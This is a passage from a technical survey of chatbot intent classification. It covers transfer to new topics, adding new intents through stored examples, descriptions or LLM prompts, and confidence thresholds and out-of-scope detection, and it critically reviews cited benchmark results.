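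This is a small penalty, but many of the 12 domains are about software, so the training data includes similar domains. TOP-ID also trained on unlabelled text from the target domain, so the topic wasn't entirely new to it. Its task also suits transfer unusually well, because extracting "prune" and "roses" requires no knowledge of gardening when the grammar shows their roles. A working assistant would still need another step to match the phrase to an action it can perform.

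### Subjects where transfer is uneven

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Knowledge Construction in Online Learning*, tested transfer between school and university subjects, using learners' comments on educational YouTube videos. Their classifier sorts comments into four categories: *share* (contributing information), *explore* (questioning or disagreeing), *integrate* (bringing ideas together or applying them) and everything else. They trained it on 20,000 comments from science channels, where it reached a macro-F1 of 0.841. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the separate categories, with equal weight for each. They then labelled 600 comments in each of four other subjects. The last column uses a larger sample with extra examples of the rare categories:

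| Subject | Classifier, macro-F1 | Second human coder, macro-F1 | Classifier on *share*, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.864 | 0.949 | 0.778 |
| Programming | 0.818 | 0.876 | 0.661 |
| Language learning | 0.707 | 0.893 | 0.455 |
| Music | 0.705 | 0.923 | 0.543 |

Scores for medicine and programming were about the same as for science, while scores for language learning and music were more than 13 points lower. Some of the drop in language learning comes from a different mix of comments. Only about 16 of the 600 comments were *explore* and 11 were *integrate*, so a few mistakes in those categories lower the whole average.

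The mix doesn't explain the *share* scores, however. *Share* scored 0.799 in science and 0.455 in language learning, while *integrate* never fell below 0.779 in any subject. Human coders still agreed on music and language, so the comments weren't hopelessly ambiguous. Wang and colleagues note that *share* covers a wider range of behaviour than the other categories. I also think that to recognise when a comment contributes information, a classifier probably has to learn what counts as information in that subject, which differs between a piano lesson and a physics lecture.

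### Argument classifiers that learn the dataset

Argument mining is the task of picking out sentences that make an argument. In *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining*, Feger, Boland and Dietze (2025) found that it transfers badly, even though "because" and "therefore" do the same job in every debate. They took 17 datasets, including medical abstracts, presidential debates and tweets, and drew equal numbers of arguments and other sentences from each. They trained BERT, RoBERTa and two related encoders on one dataset at a time and tested them on all the others.

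The best score on a model's own dataset averaged 0.79 macro-F1. Of the transfer tests, 97% scored below that, 62% below 0.65, and 8% below 0.5, which is roughly what guessing would achieve.

Feger and colleagues tested what the models had learned by deleting function words, connectives and punctuation, about half of each sentence. For example, "They should increase more routes to make people transport more easily" became "increase routes people transport easily". This should have greatly lowered the score of a model that recognised arguments by their structure, but on the medical abstracts the best score only fell from 0.89 to 0.87. The models could evidently do most of that task from content words alone.

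Transfer scores also barely changed after the deletion, with RoBERTa staying at 0.57, but this is weaker evidence because a score so close to guessing cannot fall much. WRAP, the only model specially pretrained to distinguish inference from plain information, had the best average (0.61) and dropped the most after the deletion (by 0.05), so it was probably using some of the structure.

A change of topic is only part of the explanation. The datasets come from different genres and use different definitions of an argument, so the same sentence could count as an argument in one and not in another. In Ben-David and colleagues' terms, λ is large, and a model could not fix that by paying more attention to "because". A company that keeps its intent list and labelling rules when it adds a topic avoids this part of the problem. The shortcut remains a risk, but more varied training data reduces it. Models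 trained on 16 datasets and tested on the remaining one averaged 0.63 to 0.66, compared with 0.56 to 0.61 for models trained on a single dataset.

### Which intents transfer best

An intent like *exit* should transfer well because people express it in a few stock ways ("goodbye", "that's all, thanks") that don't depend on the topic. Disagreement is harder because, although "I don't agree" works anywhere, people also disagree by stating a fact. For example, "Plenty of couples are happily married" rejects the claim that marriage is outdated but supports the claim that marriage makes people happy. The classifier therefore has to take into account the claim and how the message relates to it. This difficulty is common in stance detection, which decides whether a message is for or against something, and it also arises when a debating chatbot like BEA has to recognise *reject*.

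*NLU++* (Casanueva, Vulić and colleagues, 2022) is a dataset of banking and hotel requests that separates general intents from topical ones. Each request is broken into small labels. For example, "Why can't I amend my restaurant booking?" gets *why*, *change*, *restaurant*, *booking* and *not working*. Of the 62 labels, 26 are generic and occur in both domains, so examples of *change* or *cancel* from a bank can help to train a hotel's classifier.

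Generic labels aren't always easy, though. In the same dataset, people mention an overdraft or a swimming pool in only a few ways, but use many different phrasings to say that something isn't working. Wording that signals a general intent can also have a more specific meaning in a new deployment. "I'd like to close this now" ends a debate, but at a bank it may be about an account.

In tests, intent classifiers transfer poorly between banking and hotels. *MULTI3NLU++* (2022), a multilingual version of the dataset, reports English cross-domain F1 scores of 35.2 and 43.4 with a frozen encoder and the largest training set. Part of the reason may be that some labels exist in only one domain, including 22 of the 48 banking labels.

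*Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting* (2026) gives some direct evidence that speech acts help across topics. It tests models that predict when an online discussion will turn hostile. Models given speech-act information generally did better on datasets they hadn't trained on. But when models were trained on technical discussions on GitHub and tested on open debates on Reddit, the best macro-F1 was only 36.19, partly because a threshold tuned on the GitHub data didn't suit the Reddit data.

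### Large language models and new topics

An LLM that works from a prompt hasn't been trained on data from the old deployment, so it can't have learned that this bank's card customers usually report faults. Fine-tuning it reintroduces the risk of learning such patterns. *Reasoning over Object Descriptions Improves Coreference Resolution in Task-Based Dialogue Systems* (2026) tested this on a related task, identifying which item in a shop a customer means. Fine-tuned LLMs scored about 71 F1 on fashion and 79 on furniture when trained on the same domain, but substantially lower when trained on the other. Models that reasoned from a few examples in the prompt were less affected by the change of domain.

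*Evaluating and Enhancing Out-of-Domain Generalization of Task-Oriented Dialog Systems for Task Completion* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion for complete dialogue systems. Fine-tuned LLMs handled unseen domains better than large proprietary LLMs that worked from prompts alone. Differences in training probably explain much of the disagreement. The shopping models learned from a single domain, while the 2025 system learned several tasks from written instructions, and its designers augmented the descriptions of each domain's functions to help the model adapt to new domains.

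In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger (2026) fine-tuned LLMs on many classification tasks, each with its own prompt, and found that performance also improved on unseen tasks in adjacent domains. However, when the type of data stayed the same as in training but the prompt asked for a completely different classification, the models could fail to follow the new prompt. A company's fine-tuned LLM might therefore handle a new product but fail to follow rewritten instructions for an old one. Mixing general instruction-following examples into the training reduced the problem and, when done well, kept the gains in classification.

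## New intents

A new topic doesn't change the list of intents, but companies often change the list themselves. BEA's list grew from six intents to 13 in a year, and its developers retrained the classifier. Suppose the bank from the first section starts letting customers freeze a card for a few days. It now needs a *freeze card* intent alongside *lost card*, *failed top-up* and *reverted top-up*. Whether adding it requires training depends on whether the classifier stores its information about each intent in trained weights or in something that people can edit.

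### Why a classification head can't output a new intent

The bank's classification head has one row of weights for each of its three old intents. *Freeze card* has no row and therefore no score, so its probability is zero for every message, however good the encoder is.

Softmax still divides all the probability among the old intents. The classifier could therefore label "Can I pause my card for a week?" as *lost card* with enough confidence to pass the threshold, and the bank would cancel a card the customer still has.

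The usual way to set a fourth row's weights is to fine-tune on a mix of examples of the new and old intents. A shortcut is to fill the row with the average vector of a few labelled examples of the new intent. For that intent alone, the head then compares the message with those examples, because the score equals the message's average dot product with them.

Rodrigues and Vas split CLINC150 into two imaginary apps with 75 intents each. They fine-tuned a RoBERTa classifier on the first app, and it scored 96.8% there and exactly 0% on the second. The classifier can only output the 75 intents it was trained on, so it would score 0% on the second app with any encoder. The score therefore isn't evidence that RoBERTa's vectors fail to separate the new intents.

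### Comparing the message with stored examples

Mehri and Eric (2020), in *Example-Driven Intent Prediction with Observers*, removed the head and trained the encoder to compare messages. If u is the vector of the new message and vᵢ is the vector of stored example i, the classifier computes:

αᵢ = exp(u · vᵢ) / [exp(u · v₁) + … + exp(u · vₙ)]

P(intent c) = the sum of αᵢ over all examples with label c

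Suppose the bank stores two examples of *freeze card* and two of *lost card*. The dot products with the message are 2.0 and 1.0 for the *freeze card* examples, and 1.5 and 0.5 for the *lost card* examples. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72, 4.48 and 1.65, which add up to 16.24. *Freeze card* gets (7.39 + 2.72) / 16.24 = 0.62 and *lost card* gets 0.38. None of the weights are specific to one intent, so the bank can add a new intent by storing examples of it.

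Because the rule adds up shares, it favors intents with more examples. If *lost card* had 100 examples and *freeze card* had five, and the message were equally similar to all of them, *freeze card* would get less than 5% of the total. A bank that adds an intent to an existing store of examples should therefore balance the number of examples per intent or average the shares within each intent. Mehri and Eric's test of new intents avoided the problem by using ten examples per intent.

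In that test, they left four to ten intents out of training, put examples of them back into the store afterwards, and measured accuracy on the missing intents alone, averaging over 30 runs. They also moved whole classifiers between datasets, including HWU64, which has 64 home-assistant intents. These are the accuracies, in percent:

| | Banking77 | CLINC150 | HWU64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New intents, ten stored examples each, no retraining | 84.9 | 94.4 | 85.3 |
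| Best model trained on every intent, ten examples each | 86.0 | 94.0 | 86.3 |
| Encoder trained on a different dataset | 78.0–85.8 | 91.3–92.5 | 83.6–86.3 |
| Encoder trained on the same dataset, all examples | 93.8 | 97.3 | 93.0 |

Adding a few intents to a familiar list barely lowered performance, while replacing the whole list lowered it by 5 to 16 points. The largest drop came when an encoder trained on home-assistant requests was tested on banking questions. The published figures don't show how many messages shifted from the old intents to the new ones, which a bank would want to know.

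Accuracy on new intents depends heavily on the encoder. Similarity between ordinary encodings often reflects the topic of a message more than the request. In one of Mehri and Eric's examples, a version of their classifier labelled "It is too loud. Decrease the volume" as *volume up* because its nearest neighbours included "Make sound louder". They reduced such errors by changing how BERT represents a message. They added 20 extra positions, called observers, that take in information from the words but pass none back, and averaged the observers' vectors. This raised accuracy on new Banking77 intents from 67.4% to 84.9%.

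The store can be small if the encoder has already been trained on the intents. With about five stored examples per intent, accuracy on Banking77 fell only from 93.8% to 92.8%. With about one per intent, accuracy fell to 80.4% on Banking77 and 68.4% on CLINC150, perhaps because some intents had no stored example.

### Matching the message with a description

A designer who has no examples can describe the intent instead. The classifier then scores the message x against each description d and picks the intent with the highest score:

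predicted intent = the c that maximises s(x, d_c)

The scoring function s is the same for every intent, so adding a new description adds a possible answer. In a simple version, s is the dot product of the message and description vectors, and the description vector replaces a row in W. In a slower version, an encoder processes the message and description together and outputs one number.

This design spread through SGD (Schema-Guided Dialogue), the dialogue collection from the previous section. Each service in SGD has a schema, which contains written descriptions of its intents and of the details it needs, such as a date. *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* (2026) traces SGD to the difficulty of scaling systems with a predefined list. *The Eighth Dialog System Technology Challenge* (2019) used the dataset for a competition whose test set includes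 many services absent from training. Its baseline was a BERT model that took the conversation and the descriptions as input and had no domain-specific parameters.

Description-based models can be sensitive to wording. SGD's descriptions have a uniform style in both training and test data, so a model can do well by getting used to that style. SGD-X is a version of the dataset that tests for this. More than 400 crowdworkers rewrote the names and descriptions, and the dataset's creators sorted the results into five versions, each further from the original, according to *More Robust Schema-Guided Dialogue State Tracking via Tree-Based Paraphrase Ranking* (2023). *Zero-Shot Generalizable End-to-End Task-Oriented Dialog System using Context Summarization and Domain Schema* (2023) reports that two of the best description-based models did significantly worse on these versions. Those models track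 everything a user has asked for in a conversation, which is a broader task than identifying the intent.

*SAGE* (2026) presents a program for judging the work of dialogue systems. Its F1 fell from 0.864 with the original wording to 0.628 with versions rewritten by crowdworkers. Nearly all of the loss came from a component that compares texts, while rule-based checks that identify each detail by a fixed code stayed stable. The program gave the same verdict on 99.3% of cases whichever rewritten version it used, so a single bad paraphrase can't explain the drop. Some of the drop may be legitimate, because the crowdworkers drew on the context of the whole service and their versions don't always mean quite the same as the originals.

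### Listing the intents in a prompt

An LLM can read the whole list at once. In principle, the rule is to choose the label with the highest probability given the prompt:

predicted intent = the label ℓ in the list that maximises P(ℓ | instructions, list, message)

Most systems let the model write an answer and then look it up in the list of intents. The model can write something that isn't on the list, which counts as an error. One small reasoning model that Ganesh and colleagues tested scored zero on MASSIVE because it used up its 20-token limit on reasoning before reaching an answer.

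Rodrigues and Vas gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the list for one of their two apps at a time, with no examples. These are the results, in percent, with the whole-dataset scores from the first section for comparison:

| Test | Fine-tuned RoBERTa | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First app's 75 intents | 96.8 | 94.3 |
| Second app's 75 intents, new to RoBERTa | 0.0 | 93.9 |
| All of CLINC150 | 89.1 | 88.5 |
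| – messages that fit one of the 150 intents | 96.0 | 89.2 |
| – out-of-scope messages recognised as such | 58.1 | 85.6 |
| ATIS | 95.9 | 84.1 |

The LLM did equally well on both apps when only the list of intents changed. It did about five points worse when it had to choose among all 150 intents. Part of that drop may come from the added option to answer that no intent fits, but a longer list also contains more intents that resemble each other.

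The tie between RoBERTa and the LLM on the whole of CLINC150 depends on the mix of test messages. RoBERTa was 6.8 points ahead on messages that fit an intent and 27.5 points behind on those that didn't (out-of-scope messages). If s is the share of out-of-scope messages, the two are level when 6.8 × (1 − s) = 27.5 × s, or s = 0.20. The test set has 18%. In a deployment with 5%, the same scores would give RoBERTa 94.1% overall and the LLM 89.0%. Rodrigues and Vas call the accuracy on ordinary messages "comparable", which understates RoBERTa's lead.

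For the speech test, a synthetic voice read 120 CLINC150 queries, and the speech recogniser Whisper transcribed the audio with and without added white noise. On clean audio, the LLM got 98.3% right and a word-count classifier 92.5%. At the loudest noise level, where the word error rate was 28.9%, the LLM got 92.5% and the classifier 80.0%. The LLM's lead grew from seven queries to 15, which is a small number to base a conclusion on. RoBERTa, the classifier a company would actually use, wasn't in the test, so nobody knows whether the LLM would have beaten it.

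The encoder is faster and cheaper than the LLM. The LLM's median response took about twice the 500 milliseconds that Rodrigues and Vas consider the limit for conversation, and one response in twenty took more than 1,787 milliseconds. A thousand LLM requests cost $0.25. Rodrigues and Vas put the encoder's cost per request at zero, which leaves out the cost of the computer it runs on.

There are other reasons to be careful about generalising. They tested only one LLM and one encoder, in English. CLINC150's labels are unusually easy to understand (*report_lost_card*, *oil_change_when*), and the two apps had no overlapping intents. The data has also been public since 2019, so it may have been in the LLM's pretraining data. The researchers have experience running a commercial voice platform where every customer has a different list of intents, which is the situation in which they found the LLM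 most useful. To their credit, they also reported that the LLM did clearly worse than the encoder on ATIS.

The comparison also omits the most obvious alternative to the LLM, an encoder that uses stored examples. Mehri and Eric's encoder reached 94.4% on new CLINC150 intents with ten examples each, about the same as the LLM with none. Their test was easier in one respect, since the encoder had trained on most of the dataset's other intents. Still, the 0% score was due to the classification head, and a team that can write ten good examples per intent may not need an LLM to avoid retraining.

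### Lists from real companies

Results look worse on intent lists that companies wrote for their own use. HINT3 collects messages sent to three Indian companies' chatbots: Curekart sells health supplements, Sofmattress sells mattresses, and Powerplay11 runs fantasy cricket games. Ganesh and colleagues tested 41 open models on datasets that included all three. The models were mostly from 2024 or earlier and had up to 9 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single graphics card. The prompts gave the label names without definitions or examples.

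The best model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, averaged 0.660 across six groups of datasets. The highest score by any model was 99.8% on SNIPS, a smart-assistant dataset with seven intents, 83.6% on CLINC150, 70.8% on Banking77 and 53.7% on Powerplay11. Instruction tuning mattered more than moderate differences in size. An instruction-tuned model with 3 billion parameters averaged 0.632, while a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family without instruction tuning averaged 0.600.

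Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Adapt Large Language Models to One-Shot In-Context Intent Classification*, tested a different approach on the same three companies. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 13 of the 16 datasets in their IC-collection, covering more than 700 intents, and kept the three companies' datasets for testing. Each training prompt contained a list of intents, with one example of each, and a message to classify. The examples changed from prompt to prompt, so the model had to learn how to use a list. They then tested the model with the three companies' lists, which share only a few intents, such as *cancel order*, with the training data.

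| Model and prompt | Curekart | Powerplay11 | Sofmattress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 41 small open models, names only | 76.0 | 53.7 | 73.1 |
| Tuned 7B model, names only | 68.7 | 59.8 | 77.6 |
| The same model, one example per intent in the prompt | 80.9 | 66.5 | 83.9 |
| Tuned 7B model, one example in training and prompt | 83.2 | 67.3 | 88.5 |
| GPT-4-turbo, one example per intent | 85.6 | 65.7 | 85.8 |

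Giving the model a single example per intent raised its score by 6 to 12 points without changing its weights. Adding up to two more examples for the intents it most often missed raised its best version from 68.9% to 73.8% on Powerplay11, above the 72.8% scored by a version trained on the three companies' own data. The gain is somewhat inflated if Shin and colleagues found the weak intents by looking at the test messages, but a sensible team would add examples where a classifier fails anyway.

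This comes closest to a classifier that needs training only once, even when the intents change. It needs varied training data. Training it on three datasets instead of 13 lowered its score on Curekart from 83.2% to 76.8%. Doubling the number of training examples per intent, from ten to 20, also lowered the score, to 78.9%.

### A benchmark on which frontier models score below 60%

Yin, Li and Carenini (2026), in *IntentGrasp*, reported much worse results with much stronger models. They turned 49 datasets into multiple-choice questions with at most ten options and rewrote unclear labels as full statements. On the main set of 12,909 questions, or samples of it, Gemini 3.1 Pro had an F1 of 59.7, Claude Opus 4.7 had 57.3 and GPT-5.4 had 50.7. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 46.6, compared with 88.5% on CLINC150 in Rodrigues and Vas's tests.

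On the Gem Set, a harder set of 470 questions, 17 of 20 models did worse than random guessing. Yin and colleagues kept only questions that every open model had answered wrongly on its first run, then balanced the domains, so the low scores of those models follow from the selection. The commercial models played no part in the selection, but they may choose the same plausible wrong answers. A question whose official answer is wrong is also especially likely to pass this filter.

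The main set also has fewer questions from some datasets than its description suggests. Yin and colleagues describe removing duplicates and randomly sampling up to 500 questions per dataset, but the set has only 90 questions from CLINC150, which has 5,500 test queries, and 63 from SNIPS. Duplicates are unlikely to account for so many missing queries. If another step removed easy questions, the scores understate how well these models handle ordinary requests. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's results suggest this may have happened. In Ganesh and colleagues' tests, it averaged 82.2% on CLINC150, Banking77 and SNIPS, choosing among up to 150 labels. It scored 42.0 on IntentGrasp's daily-life questions, which include those three datasets, even though it had at most ten options. The answer format and the other datasets in that domain may explain part of the gap.

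Much of IntentGrasp also tests tasks unlike a chatbot's, such as identifying why a scientist cited a paper, what a propagandist hoped to achieve, or why an author edited a sentence. For comparison, Yin and colleagues give a human score of 81.1, which they estimated largely from how often the original annotators agreed. Many of the 49 datasets have no agreement figure.

They also fine-tuned small models on the benchmark's training data, and the F1 of Qwen3-4B on the main set rose from 38.1 to 70.5. To see whether this carried over to new domains, they repeated the training 12 times, leaving out one domain each time. Scores on the missing domain always rose, which they describe as strong generalisation. The sizes are less impressive:

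| Domain (share of main set) | Before training | Domain left out of training | All domains in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily life (56%) | 50.3 | 55.1 | 87.7 |
| Smart assistants (10%) | 30.6 | 32.1 | 44.9 |
| General requests (4.5%) | 53.6 | 77.8 | 86.9 |
| E-commerce (4%) | 23.5 | 24.3 | 47.7 |

The average gain on a domain left out of the training data was about 4.8 points, weighting all 12 domains by their share of the questions, compared with 32.4 points when every domain was included, so only about 15% of the benefit carried over. General requests did far better than most, probably because some of them come from NLU++, whose banking and hotel requests resemble the daily-life data that remained in training. Shin and colleagues saw better transfer, but their new domains were all customer chatbots and their prompts included an example of each new intent.

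### Why the same model can do well on one list and badly on another

Model size and question selection explain some of the spread, but the labels also explain a lot. Some overlap, such as *play music* and *music query* in MASSIVE. Confusing these two was the most common error for 21 of the 41 models that Ganesh and colleagues tested. The models came from many developers, so a quirk of training is an unlikely cause. The prompt gave the two short names without explaining how they differ.

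Other labels are too short to be clear. In a dataset about scientific citations, the label "uses" means that the citing paper uses data or methods from the cited paper. The word alone doesn't make this clear, so Yin and colleagues rewrote the label. Abbreviations can also be unclear, so Shin and colleagues spelled them out and put all label names in one format. When they skipped this step in both training and testing, accuracy fell by 2.8 points on Powerplay11 and 3.6 on Sofmattress, but hardly changed on Curekart.

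House conventions are the hardest to deal with because the intent names look clear. ATIS has combined intents such as *flight+airfare*, and Claude often returned sensible combinations that weren't the official ones. *Dynamic Label Name Refinement for Few-Shot Dialogue Intent Classification* (Park, Baek and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a shop. When a customer wrote, "Hey I didn't receive the ordered product its incomplete", the model chose *refunds_returns_replacements*, but the official answer is *delay_in_parcel*. The model's choice is reasonable going by the label names, but it is wrong because that shop's staff handle incomplete orders as delays. A model can learn this only from an example or a written rule.

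People also find these lists difficult. Yin and colleagues report agreement rates of 73.4% to 80.0% for the three HINT3 datasets. A classifier can exceed these rates by learning the habits of whoever settled the final labels, and Shin and colleagues reached 90.4% on Curekart with extra examples. But where informed people disagree on one message in four, buying a larger model is unlikely to solve the problem.

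### Writing and testing definitions

Park and colleagues tested how much better label names help. For each message, their system fetches the 20 most similar labelled examples, uses an LLM to rewrite any unclear label names based on those examples, and then has an LLM classify the message using the new names. For instance, it changed *verify_pan*, which refers to an Indian tax card, to *verify_pan_card_details* to distinguish it from intents about bank verification.

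Clearer label names raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy on Powerplay11 from 70.9% to 76.1%. On CLINC150, where the names were already clear, accuracy rose only half a point. Asking the model to reason step by step with the old names instead lowered its Powerplay11 accuracy to 67.0%. Renaming also reduced the average similarity between the label names' vectors from 0.86 to 0.74.

Renaming the intents once will probably bring a smaller gain, because Park and colleagues found that new names worked better when they were tailored to each message, which takes a second LLM call. Using a larger model to write the names didn't always help. A 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on Banking77 rose from 77.3% to 80.8% when it used names from a 7-billion-parameter model instead of its own, but its accuracy fell on Curekart and Sofmattress.

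*Label-Centric Knowledge Retrieval for Zero-Shot Text Classification* (2026) uses a powerful LLM to write a definition of every label before classification, along with rules for telling apart the pairs most likely to be confused. A cheaper LLM then classifies each message with the relevant definitions and rules in its prompt. Including only a few relevant rules worked nearly as well as including all of them, so the prompts can stay short.

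Definitions written this way can clarify what a label ordinarily means, but they can't include a company's own conventions, such as how the shop treats incomplete orders, unless somebody tells the LLM about them. For the bank's new intent, a useful definition might be: "The customer has the card or expects to find it, and wants to block it for a while. If the customer thinks the card is gone for good, choose *lost card*." The second sentence matters most because it separates the two intents, and the bank's staff have to decide where to draw that line.

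Using an LLM therefore replaces training with writing and testing definitions. This is usually quicker, and people who know the business can do it without knowing machine learning. But the model can still misclassify messages when a definition seems clear to its author, and the losses on SGD-X show how much a harmless-looking change of wording can matter. The team needs labelled messages to test a new definition, including messages for the old intents. The model processes the whole list of definitions each time, so adding a sentence about frozen cards can change how it classifies messages about lost cards.

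## Confidence thresholds, out-of-scope requests and a new mix of requests

A classifier can rank the right intent first and still fail the user, because the system acts only if the top share reaches the confidence threshold. In the first section, the bank's classifier gave a top-up question scores of 0.5, 3.0 and 2.0, so *failed top-up* got a share of 0.69. If a customer in the bank's new country asks the same question in less familiar words and all three scores are half as large, *failed top-up* still ranks first, but its share falls to 0.53. With a threshold of 0.6, the system would ask this customer to rephrase, even though it would act on the original question.

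Now suppose the classifier ranks the right intent first for 90 of every 100 messages in both countries. In the old country, 81 of those 90 reach the threshold, so the classifier rejects nine correct answers. In the new country, only 54 reach it, so the classifier rejects 36. A lower threshold for the new country would recover many of those 36 without retraining.

A drop in accuracy is harder to notice when confidence stays high, because the old threshold lets more wrong answers through without the system asking users to rephrase.

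Both are failures of calibration. A well-calibrated classifier is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 0.8. To measure calibration error, researchers group predictions by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. The usual fix is temperature scaling, which divides every score by a number T before the softmax step. The new customer's scores look as if they had been divided by a T of 2, and a T of 0.5 would restore them. Temperature scaling never changes which intent ranks first, so it can't correct a wrong answer.

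### Moving a threshold between languages

Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, tested 25 open models that return a probability for every option in a list. For each model, they found the lowest confidence threshold at which 95% of the accepted English answers were right, then applied it to the same questions in 13 other languages. Accuracy among accepted answers fell to 92.6% on average and to 90.0% in Tamil, where the error rate was twice the intended 5%. The models' confidence fell only about half as much as their accuracy. These figures pool many tasks; on the MASSIVE intents alone, accuracy fell by 5.5 points and confidence by 3.1.

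A threshold fitted on 50 labelled Tamil items brought accuracy among accepted answers back to 93.4%, rising to 94.5% with 200 items and 94.8% with 500. However, the system answers less often. To reach 95% accuracy, the models had to reject 40% of their Tamil answers, compared with 14% of their answers to the same questions in English. Confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones less well in Tamil, and rescaling the confidence scores cannot fix that.

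Vangala and Vangala (2026), in *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*, found larger gaps with a low-compute classifier that sorts news in 16 African languages by topic, using counts of words and word fragments. Their system lists every plausible label for a text and acts only if there is exactly one. They set the threshold so that the list would contain the correct label for 90% of texts. One threshold for all languages met this target on average, but the list contained the correct label for 96.4% of texts in Nigerian Pidgin and 77.5% in Somali.

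Separate thresholds brought every language to between 89% and 91%, with no change to the classifier. The accuracy of automatic Somali labels rose from 79.5% to 94.4%, but people had to handle 42.9% of Somali articles, up from 9.5%. The Somali threshold may be stricter than an organisation needs, because the method limits wrong automatic labels to at most 10% of all articles and the actual Somali figure works out at about 3%. A team that can accept 10% could measure its errors directly and choose a looser threshold.

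Vangala and Vangala also tested tweet sentiment in Oromo and Tigrinya, which were absent from the training data for that task. With the shared threshold, the classifier labelled 9% of Oromo and 17% of Tigrinya tweets automatically, about as accurately as random guessing among the three options. Separate thresholds sent at least 95% of the tweets to a person. This prevents the errors but leaves almost nothing automated, so a classifier in this position needs training.

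They consider 100 to 200 labels per language enough, as long as the labels come from the traffic the system will see. When they set thresholds on AfriSenti's official development tweets and tested on its official test tweets, the lists contained the correct label for only 79.8% of Moroccan Arabic tweets. After they shuffled the same tweets and split them at random, the figure was 90%.

Raising the threshold isn't always safe either. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports that rejecting more cases can lower accuracy on the remaining cases for groups where a model already does badly. In those groups, the model's confidence was sometimes higher when it was wrong than when it was right. A team therefore needs to check accuracy above the threshold separately for each group.

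### Confidence scores from LLMs

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes three signals of an LLM's confidence: the probabilities of the words in its answer, the confidence it states when asked ("I am 80% sure"), and behaviour such as hedging or refusing. These signals aren't interchangeable, so a team can't tune a threshold on one and apply it to another.

*Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal, 2026) measured word probabilities on MASSIVE intents for three small open models, with labelled examples in the prompt. Calibration error was 10.7 to 21.2 points with randomly chosen examples, and 7.1 to 11.3 points with examples chosen for their similarity to the message.

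Their remedy, CalibFormer, uses the examples in the prompt as a small test set. It compares the LLM's prediction for each example with the known label, then estimates the probability that the LLM's answer to the new message is right. CalibFormer reduced the error to between 3.9 and 5.2 points, while temperature scaling on the same examples left it at about 7 to 9. They had trained it on other LLMs and tasks, so it needs no training for a new list of intents. It does need the LLM's probabilities, which commercial services expose only in part. Dhar and colleagues tested one commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, but not on intents.

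A model can have low calibration error and still be too inaccurate to use. Of the 41 models that Ganesh and colleagues ran on MASSIVE, the best calibrated was right 3% of the time, and the most accurate had a calibration error of 33.5 points.

### Detecting out-of-scope requests

A threshold also has to catch requests that match no intent. The simplest method rejects a message if its largest softmax share is too low. But an intent can get a high share even when every intent scores badly, as the first section showed.

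Another method measures how far the message's vector is from the vectors of known examples and rejects the message if the nearest one is too far away. This avoids the softmax problem, but it works only if the encoder places unsupported requests away from supported ones.

Designers can also train an extra "none of these" class. The difficulty is finding examples of it, since users can ask for anything. Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues (2025), in *DROID*, used questions from a reading-comprehension dataset and also made artificial examples by blending the vectors of two messages with different intents:

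h(none) = θ · h(message 1) + (1 − θ) · h(message 2), with θ drawn at random between 0 and 1

DROID feeds the vectors from two frozen encoders into a small trained network. It rejects a message if "none of these" wins or if the top share is below 0.7. To test it on Banking77, Rashwan and colleagues left out some of the intents and used messages with those intents as out-of-scope requests, along with CLINC150's 1,200 out-of-scope queries. These are the F1 scores, in percent, with three-quarters of the intents known:

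| Method | Supported intents | Out-of-scope |
|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax share | 85.0 | 46.1 |
| Distance to known examples (local outlier factor) | 84.2 | 54.2 |
| Trained "none of these" class | 85.1 | 59.9 |
| A learned boundary around each intent (DA-ADB) | 85.9 | 69.4 |
| DROID | 89.1 | 91.2 |

The methods perform similarly on supported intents but very differently on out-of-scope requests. Some of DROID's lead comes from adapting one encoder to unlabelled chatbot queries. With a generic version of that encoder, DROID still scored 83.8 on out-of-scope requests, well ahead of the other methods. The adaptation text and the 1,200 out-of-scope queries both came from CLINC150, so the adapted encoder may have had an advantage on those queries.

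Rashwan and colleagues write that they tuned the threshold on supported messages only, but that can't easily explain the value of 0.7. On supported messages, a higher threshold can only turn right answers into rejections, so tuning for the best accuracy would normally give a threshold of zero. Elsewhere they list 221 unrelated questions in the tuning data, which would explain the higher value. A team that has no out-of-scope examples can instead choose the threshold that accepts, say, 95% of supported messages, but it won't know how many unsupported messages that threshold also accepts.

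### Why near misses are harder

By my count, about 60% of the out-of-scope messages in that Banking77 test came from CLINC150, so they had nothing to do with the bank's supported topics. The published score combines these with the other, banking-related ones, which are probably harder to reject.

Suppose the bank hasn't yet added *freeze card*. "Can I pause my card for a week?" might have a similarity of 0.86 to the nearest *lost card* example, while "my plastic's gone walkabout", a real report of a lost card, might score only 0.78. Any threshold that rejects the first message would also reject the second. A question about the height of Everest might score 0.2, so almost any threshold would reject it.

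*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (Shaheen and Mendelson, 2026) tested detectors based on the internal features and text probabilities of two Gemma 2 models. It reports AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random out-of-scope text as more unusual than a random in-scope one (0.5 is guessing). AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.999 when the in-scope texts were newsgroup posts and the out-of-scope texts were unrelated material such as film reviews. It was between 0.74 and 0.87 on CLINC150's own out-of-scope queries. Set to catch 95% of those queries, the detectors would also have rejected between 48% and 83% of in-scope requests.

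The supported texts differ between the two tests, so near misses may not account for the whole gap. Shaheen and Mendelson blame CLINC150's fine-grained intents, many of which activate the same internal features. They also found that when business news was the supported topic, the articles a detector failed to reject were often science and technology articles about company earnings, such as a report of Intel's profits. Accepting such an article is hard to call a mistake, and a better threshold wouldn't determine which topic it belongs to.

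### Letting an LLM decline

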